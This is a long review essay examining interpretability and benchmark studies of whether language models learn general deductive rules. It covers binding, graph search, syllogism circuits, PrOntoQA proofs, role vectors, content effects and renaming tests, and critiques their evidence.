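They did test a name absent from training. They removed all problems containing the letter p, trained five models on the rest, and tested them on problems with p. The best scored 93%, and they interpret the shortfall as evidence of shortcuts. However, each problem has nine letters, and only two of them matter when following the chain from the start. A model that guessed whenever p was one of those two would score

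1 − (2/9)(1/2) ≈ 89%

So 93% is little evidence of a general rule. The missing 7% is also weak evidence against one, because the models never processed p's vector during training.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found a general mechanism and a shortcut in the same model. Its task was to give the value of z in 17-line programs with assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q. Chains had up to four hops, and other assignments were distractors. The model got over 99.9% of new programs right.

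Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched in activations from the altered program. When the number was further down the program, its effect moved along the chain from variable b to q to z over successive layers. One head took part in both the second and third hops, as expected if the model reuses an operation, though the trace faded partway through four-hop chains. When the number was on the first line, its effect usually went straight to the final position in an early layer. The model had learned this shortcut by the time its accuracy was 56%, and kept using it after learning the general method.

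In another experiment, Wu and colleagues swapped only the part of a vector that encoded a number or a variable name. The output changed as predicted in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names. This is strong evidence that the model represents names and values separately. But the part for names had 26 dimensions, and there were 26 letters, so it's unclear whether the model could represent a new variable name in the same way.

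### Graph search and longer proofs

A branching proof also requires the model to choose which premise to follow. Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, using graphs like those of Abbe and colleagues, in which names are points and rules are arrows. The model must output the next point on a path from start to goal.

The training data made a large difference. Random graphs rarely required looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs that required varying amounts of search and couldn't be solved with simple cues. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on new graphs.

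To recover its algorithm, they set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and measured the effect on the output. They then replaced points in the input to find which ones each important attention step depended on. The model's vector for each point recorded which other points that point could reach. Suppose bompuses are felpuses, felpuses are terpuses and terpuses are quimpuses. One layer can combine "bompus reaches felpus" with "felpus reaches terpus", and the next can join the result to what terpus reaches. The range can double with every layer, from one hop to two, four and eight.

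Saparov and colleagues call this path merging, and it accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the successful models. An untrained model showed no sign of it. However, the models didn't always merge the largest sets. A model trained to look ahead up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more, so training can limit how far a model applies even a recognisable algorithm.

With the model size fixed at eight layers, fewer runs learned the task as the graphs grew, until almost none did. For graphs of up to 31 points, the number of parameters had no clear relation to the training needed. Writing out the search steps made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training, which is a lot to infer from models this small, though they allow that much larger models might behave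 differently.

None of this explains why Lin and colleagues' models struggled with new words on two-hop problems, since two hops are well within the range of path merging.

### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2

Pretrained models are harder to analyse because they also have knowledge of the world. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, syllogisms such as

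> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …

They counted an answer as correct if the model preferred C to B. For the corrupted version, they replaced the second B with another letter, which broke the link between the premises.

Patching showed that the model reaches the answer indirectly. Some early heads raise B's score because B followed the first "All A are". Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and one head in the middle of the network then lowers B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the text. Removing the circuit lowered the model's preference for C, and keeping only the circuit's heads restored it.

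The first stage matches the wrong answer GPT-2 large gave in Anand and colleagues' test when X had a random vector, but it doesn't explain why the later correction failed there.

Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid without extra assumptions. Here are five of them:

| Form | Accuracy | Does removing the circuit do damage? | Is the circuit enough by itself? |
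|---|---|---|---|
| All B are C; some B are A; so some A are C | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| No B are C; all A are B; so no A are C | 59% | Yes | No |
| All B are C; some A are B; so some A are C | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| All C are B; no A are B; so no A are C | 4% | No | No |

The circuit alone was enough for only five of the 15 forms, and for none of the ten with a negative premise. The Fae problem also depends on a negative premise, "Felpuses are not fast". The score of 4% is far below what guessing between two terms would give, so the model must be systematically choosing the wrong one.

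With real words, the circuit was enough when the premises were true ("All men are humans"), but not when they were false ("All people are blond"). Kim and colleagues then changed the subject of the first premise, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The score difference did not change on average with letters, but it fell by an average of 0.66 with words, although results varied a lot between examples. They conclude that world knowledge from other heads contaminates the circuit.

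An invalid syllogism would be a useful further test. The premises "All A are B" and "All C are B" don't determine whether all A are C, but a model that only avoids the repeated term might still answer C.

### PrOntoQA proofs in larger models

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 7B as it wrote PrOntoQA proofs. They split each proof into ten small tasks that involved choosing a premise, copying it or drawing a conclusion. They used patching to rank the attention heads by importance, then ablated the less important ones by replacing their outputs with averages.

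About 400 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were enough to keep over 90% of its accuracy. The heads selected for drawing conclusions also worked well for copying and choosing. This suggests that these tasks share operations, perhaps similar to those of induction heads, but 400 heads are too many to identify a single algorithm.

Before about layer 16, the model combines information about related words, such as lempus and tumpus in "Lempuses are tumpuses." The heads that write the answer are all at or after that layer, and they draw on several sources at once, including the question and the proof so far. Some paths start from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same noun has a different role. Such a path can supply the right word without following the current premises, so the model seems to combine valid steps with surface copying.

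Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found much smaller sets of heads in newer models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They changed a fact or rule in the prompt and patched the activations just before the model chose its next premise or rule. Patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the original preference. This is compatible with the result from Dutta and colleagues, who measured how many heads a whole proof needs, because Nguyen and colleagues patched only a single decision and left the other heads in place.

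They also removed the heads they had identified for all three kinds of decision (choosing a premise, stopping, and choosing a rule). With ordinary written reasoning, accuracy on PrOntoQA fell almost to zero, while removing the same number of random heads did little harm. But a model that had lost only the ability to make a hop could still score about 50% by guessing True or False. The near-zero score suggests that the ablation damaged something more basic, and in one example the model could no longer read the facts in the prompt. Accuracy also fell on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The heads are clearly important for these proofs, but the ablation doesn't show that they specialise in logic.

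### Testing for roles directly

A better way to separate a role from a name is to keep the same word and change only its role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues did this with Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "dog cat dog". In ABB, it repeats the second, as in "cat dog dog". Both examples end in "dog", but the final "dog" has role A in the first and role B in the second.

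After two such examples, the model has to complete a third, such as "sun map …", where the answer is "sun" under ABA and "map" under ABB. Yang and colleagues patched activations at the final "dog" from one pattern into the other, and the model's preference shifted towards the other rule's answer. The word was the same in both cases, so the activation must have carried information about the word's role. They also found early heads that assign roles, middle heads that predict the next role, and late heads that retrieve the word with that role.

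In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on a similar task to find out when role vectors develop. They averaged activations separately over many ABA examples and many ABB examples, so that differences between individual words cancelled out. They then swapped one average for the other and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model switched to the other rule's answer.

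Models trained on two rules and a vocabulary of 100 words solved new problems, but their flip rate was only 5% when their accuracy first reached 95%. With at least 500 words, the flip rate was close to 100%. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Models with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates if training continued long enough. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore use different mechanisms, and a model's mechanism can change after its accuracy has levelled off.

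In some of Li and Webb's training sets, certain words appeared only in role A and others only in role B. The models remained highly accurate on ordinary tests. When they reversed the roles, models trained on 100 words failed if every word had a fixed role in training, but models with larger vocabularies succeeded. This agrees with Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theory, in which more varied symbols reduce the error.

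The reversed-role test would suit PrOntoQA well. In training, felpus could always be Fae's category and timpus the distractor's, and the test would swap them. Both words would have trained embeddings, so unseen tokens could not cause a fall in accuracy. Running the test with both of Lin and colleagues' losses would show whether a model trained only on answers relies more on associations with particular words.

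### Do these circuits amount to a rule?

Most of these studies can't show that a mechanism works for every name, because they tested it only on familiar symbols.

| Study | Symbols in the test | Were any absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Maltoni and Ferrara | 20 letters | No |
| Pirozelli and Cozman | 26 letters | Yes, p in one experiment |
| Wu and colleagues | 26 letters as variables | No |
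| Saparov and colleagues | Numbered points, or invented categories | No, only the graphs were new |
| Kim and colleagues | Letters, numbers and English words | Not deliberately |
| Dutta and colleagues | Invented nouns | Perhaps as words, but probably made of familiar pieces |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Letters and invented nouns | Not deliberately |
| Yang and colleagues | Random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary | Not deliberately |
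| Li and Webb | Tokens from the training vocabulary | No, but some had reversed roles |

In Li and Webb's experiments, a plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks can't learn a same/different task for symbols absent from training. The two results are compatible because Li and Webb's symbols had all occurred in training, and their network used the same embedding for a word at every position. A role vector that works across familiar words therefore doesn't prove that the model can handle a new word.

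Researchers also disagree about what would count as a rule. Yang and colleagues describe their circuit as symbol processing because its role vectors don't depend on particular words. Kim and colleagues deny that theirs involves abstract logic, partly because it first favours the wrong answer and then corrects it, which is not how a human expert would reason. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that studies of pretrained models often can't rule out sophisticated shortcuts that only approximate logic.

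If a rule is defined by behaviour, the order of the internal steps matters less than whether they give the right answers, so a circuit that corrects an early mistake could still implement a rule. The GPT-2 circuit's failure on negative premises and its sensitivity to irrelevant words are stronger evidence that it doesn't. There is better evidence that Yang and colleagues' circuit is a general mechanism for roles, but completing an ABA pattern requires no deduction. Wu and colleagues' model comes closest to a learned hop, since it follows links through a chain and reuses part of the same mechanism for each link, though only for variables it was trained on.

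## Invented words and unfamiliar proofs in large pretrained models

A small model trained from scratch on PrOntoQA has learned only the words in its training set. A large language model has trained on much of the internet, and its tokenizer can split any invented noun into pieces that appeared there many times. Prompts almost never contain unseen tokens, such as the unused entries in Gemma 3's vocabulary. New nouns therefore cause few of the problems with copying and collapsed embeddings in large models that they can cause in small ones.

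PrOntoQA's invented nouns, such as "wumpus", may not be new to a pretrained model either. Saparov and He put their generator, data and model outputs on GitHub in 2022, so the training data of any model trained since then may include thousands of these problems with their proofs. No model has memorised the premises of a freshly generated problem, but the format and most of the words could be familiar.

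Invented categories still prevent a large model from answering with world knowledge, so PrOntoQA mostly measures whether the model can reason from the prompt alone. It is a weak test of how the model handles unfamiliar vocabulary.

### GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2022

Saparov and He tested six models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. Each prompt contained eight solved problems with written proofs, then one unsolved problem. They varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the premises, and whether the premises were about fictional categories, true of the real world, or false ("All mammals are cats"). They ran 48 experiments with 400 problems each, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for a score near 50%.

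Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, beat chance. It did well on proofs with one and three hops. With five hops, its accuracy stayed above chance when the premises followed the order of the proof but fell to chance when they were in reverse order.

The model scored much higher with true categories, and its scores then did not fall when proofs went from three hops to five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip hops. The higher scores therefore partly reflect less reasoning. The model scored slightly lower with false categories than with fictional ones.

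Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion. Their strict score accepted only single hops, while their most lenient score also accepted steps that skipped a hop or combined two general statements into a third. Across the 48 experiments, answer accuracy agreed poorly with the strict score and best with the most lenient one, and Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning.

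I would put less weight on that agreement than they do.

Each point in the comparison is an average over 400 problems, so it doesn't show that the correct answer to a given problem comes with a correct proof. Saparov and He also favour the lenient score partly because it agrees with answer accuracy, so that agreement is weak evidence for either measure.

On the five-hop fictional problems, they report that 93.2% of steps were strictly valid (they followed by hops alone), 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off. They also don't rule out invalid steps as a cause of incorrect proofs. If each of five steps had an independent 93.2% chance of being valid, about 30% of proofs would contain at least one step that wasn't.

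The better evidence comes from the first deviation in each failed proof. In the largest model, this was usually a valid step in a useless direction. Suppose Fae is a felpus, felpuses are not fast, every felpus is a terpus, and the question is whether Fae is fast. The model would write "Fae is a terpus" and continue to broader categories. It sometimes returned to the correct proof, but less often the longer it had strayed. In smaller models, the first deviation was more often an invalid or skipped step.

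Saparov and He attributed the errors to poor planning. The pattern persisted when they sampled several proofs per problem and when their worked examples showed a search that recovered from wrong turns. But these problems require very little planning. In a linear hierarchy, the model only has to choose between a category's property and the next category up, and the property to look for is in the question.

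### Rules missing from the worked examples

The 2022 problems used one inference rule, and the worked examples always matched the test. Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, removed both restrictions. Their generator, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers six rules. They gave GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 eight worked examples, then a problem that needed a rule none of the examples used.

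| Rule | Example | Did models need a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (the hop) | Fae is a felpus. Felpuses are shy. So Fae is shy. | No |
| Joining with "and" | Fae is a felpus. Fae is shy. So Fae is a felpus and shy. | No |
| Splitting an "and" | Fae is a felpus and shy. So Fae is shy. | No |
| Adding an "or" | Fae is a felpus. So Fae is a felpus or a timpus. | No |
| Proof by cases | Fae is a felpus or a timpus. Felpuses are shy. Timpuses are shy. So Fae is shy. | Yes |
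| Proof by contradiction | Fae is not shy. Felpuses are shy. So Fae is not a felpus. | Yes |

The table gives the general pattern. FLAN-T5, the smallest model, couldn't learn most of the rules even from demonstrations.

The last two rules require the model to suppose something and work out what follows. In one failed proof by cases, GPT-3.5 had to show that Max is a gorpus, given that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus. It asserted without justification that Max is a tumpus, moved on to wumpuses, and then concluded that Max is a gorpus because rompuses are. The proof is invalid, but a test that scored only the answer would have given it full marks because the conclusion is correct.

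Saparov and colleagues infer that pretraining doesn't teach models to produce such suppositions. But the rules were missing only from the prompt, and the pretraining text surely contained many proofs by contradiction. Most of the models could use the two rules once given examples, so they may have failed at least partly because they didn't recognise what kind of proof the task called for.

The team also varied a proof's depth (the number of steps in sequence) and width (the number of premises per step). Models struggled with proofs longer than those in their examples, but they could combine several rules in one proof after seeing each rule separately. Separate examples sometimes worked better than examples of combined proofs.

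### Training small models on new sets of premises

Fine-tuning can teach more than eight examples in a prompt. Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, trained pretrained Qwen-2.5 models to pick out the premises that an inference needs. A small version of their task, with PrOntoQA nouns, would be:

> All felpuses are terpuses. All terpuses are quimpuses. All dumpuses are lorpuses. No quimpuses are timpuses. All wumpuses are timpuses. Which premises prove that no felpuses are wumpuses?

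The answer is every premise except the one about dumpuses. An extra or missing premise makes the whole answer wrong, so guessing hardly helps.

In meta-learning, each training example showed three solved problems with the same type of inference before the problem to solve. The comparison models trained on the same problems one at a time. Both methods computed the loss only on the answer, as in answer-only training, but the answer here was a list of premises, which is a far more informative target than True or False.

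The test used new knowledge bases (sets of premises) with invented words assigned at random, so it held out arrangements of premises but not vocabulary. The table gives accuracy in percent, with meta-learning first and ordinary fine-tuning second.

| Model size (parameters) | Lengths seen in training | Longer inferences | Shorter inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 93.1 / 85.6 | 76.4 / 63.5 | 70.9 / 56.7 |
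| 3 billion | 96.2 / 93.0 | 87.6 / 76.8 | 77.2 / 71.9 |
| 7 billion | 98.1 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 80.8 | 76.2 / 71.1 |

The drop on shorter inferences is odd because a model that had learned how to link premises in general should find a short chain easier than a long one. The errors of the 7-billion-parameter models suggest that they had partly learned how long an answer should be. On longer inferences, 82% to 90% of wrong answers lacked a necessary premise. On shorter ones, 28% to 43% of wrong answers contained all the necessary premises plus some unnecessary ones.

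GPT-4o scored 15.9% with no solved examples and 39.8% with three, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 68.0% and 88.5%. The large improvement from three examples suggests that some of the closed models' errors came from misunderstanding the task. On inferences of familiar lengths, all three meta-learning models beat both closed models, but they had trained on 1,000 problems for every combination of inference type and length.

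### Nonsense and belief in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a PrOntoQA score for a current frontier model, but the old limits don't describe such models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) opens with recent AI results in mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics at that level constantly uses proof by cases and proof by contradiction.

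In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) asked 14 models to judge whether 160 syllogisms were valid. They wrote 40 of the syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words ("blargs", "zimons"), one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 each scored at least 99%. These four models gave the same verdict on the meaningful and nonsense versions of a syllogism 96.5% to 99.2% of the time.

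Poddar and colleagues also measured belief bias, which is accuracy on problems where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. This bias was under two points for the top four models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The larger figure is misleading. The dataset labels nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and its totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" problems are invalid while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A model that rejected every syllogism would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would give it a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the content completely. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so its tendency to reject syllogisms probably explains most of its bias.

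A fairer measure compares like with like. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) define the content effect as

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

where *A* is accuracy on each kind of syllogism. A model that always gives the same verdict has a CE of 0, and one that judges only by plausibility has a CE of 1.

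When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its content effect was 0.348. Written reasoning reduced this to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, written reasoning reduced the effect from 0.213 to 0.014 and raised accuracy on valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions from 61% to 92.5%.

Inside these models, the direction that encodes "valid" stayed close to the one for "plausible", whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning. This resembles how world knowledge contaminated GPT-2's syllogism circuit. Writing out the steps seems to let a model work around its confusion of validity with plausibility without removing it.

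Small models that answer without much reasoning still show a content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this subject, reports a high one for Qwen 3 4B. The team found the model more useful for translating syllogisms into formulas for a logic prover. They also warn that the competition's ranking is sensitive to noise. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry, gives the scoring formula as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE is the content effect. If CE is in percentage points, a value of 2 is enough to halve a system's score.

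### Invented categories with exceptions

Removing world knowledge doesn't remove every bias. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented categories in conversations where later messages can overturn earlier conclusions. For example, felpuses might inherit a property from terpuses until a new message blocks the inheritance. This can't happen in PrOntoQA, because an extra premise never cancels a valid deduction.

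On the harder inheritance problems, GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning scored 70.5% when the categories formed a single line and 80.3% when they branched. It was 25 points more accurate when new information supported its previous answer than when the information defeated that answer. For Qwen3-32B, this gap was 30 points without extended reasoning and 7 with it. Extended reasoning didn't remove the gap on every type of problem, since GPT-5-mini had no gap on inheritance but a 67-point gap on problems with default rules and competing sources.

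Models can still rely on surface cues when a problem uses invented words. On Sadhu and colleagues' default-rule problems, Llama-3.1-70B treated 83.9% of negative-sounding updates as weakening a conclusion that earlier messages had already defeated. It was reacting to the negative wording, a cue that invented words don't remove. Their claim that, with invented words, correct answers can only come from reasoning over the premises is therefore too strong.

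### Renamed and reordered problems

Renaming can still hurt smaller models. In *Vernier* (2026), replacing object names with placeholders lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 9 points on 100 logical deduction problems. On questions about coloured objects, accuracy fell by 20 points for that model and 45 for a 14-billion-parameter one, though there were only 20 problems, so 45 points is nine answers. Further training on altered examples raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 80% with the original names and from 30% to 85% with placeholders. Because the gap closed while both scores rose, it looks more like a lack of practice than a fixed limit.

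Frontier models show no such drop in the small test available. *INDUCTION* (2026) tests whether models can find a logical formula that fits a set of examples. Renaming the symbols in 30 problems (P became Foo, S became Wump) raised GPT-5.2's score from 66.7% to 73.3% and lowered Gemini 3's from 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of two problems each. The original names were already meaningless letters, so renaming them removed little that the models could have relied on.

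Kelly and colleagues tested consistency on a larger scale, with 18 models and 136 families of easy tasks. Each family has four versions that differ in names, order or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. The chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain tasks, which a model fails repeatedly while getting the others right every time. The test exaggerates how often models fail this way in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and only two of the 136 families concern logical deduction.

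The length of a problem affects accuracy more clearly than the names in it do. *CogniLoad* (2025) varies the number of statements in a logic puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of puzzles with 20 statements, 56% with 100 and 27% with 250. OpenAI's o3 solved 99% with 20 statements and 94% with 100. Both are versions from spring 2025, so newer models may well stay accurate on longer puzzles.
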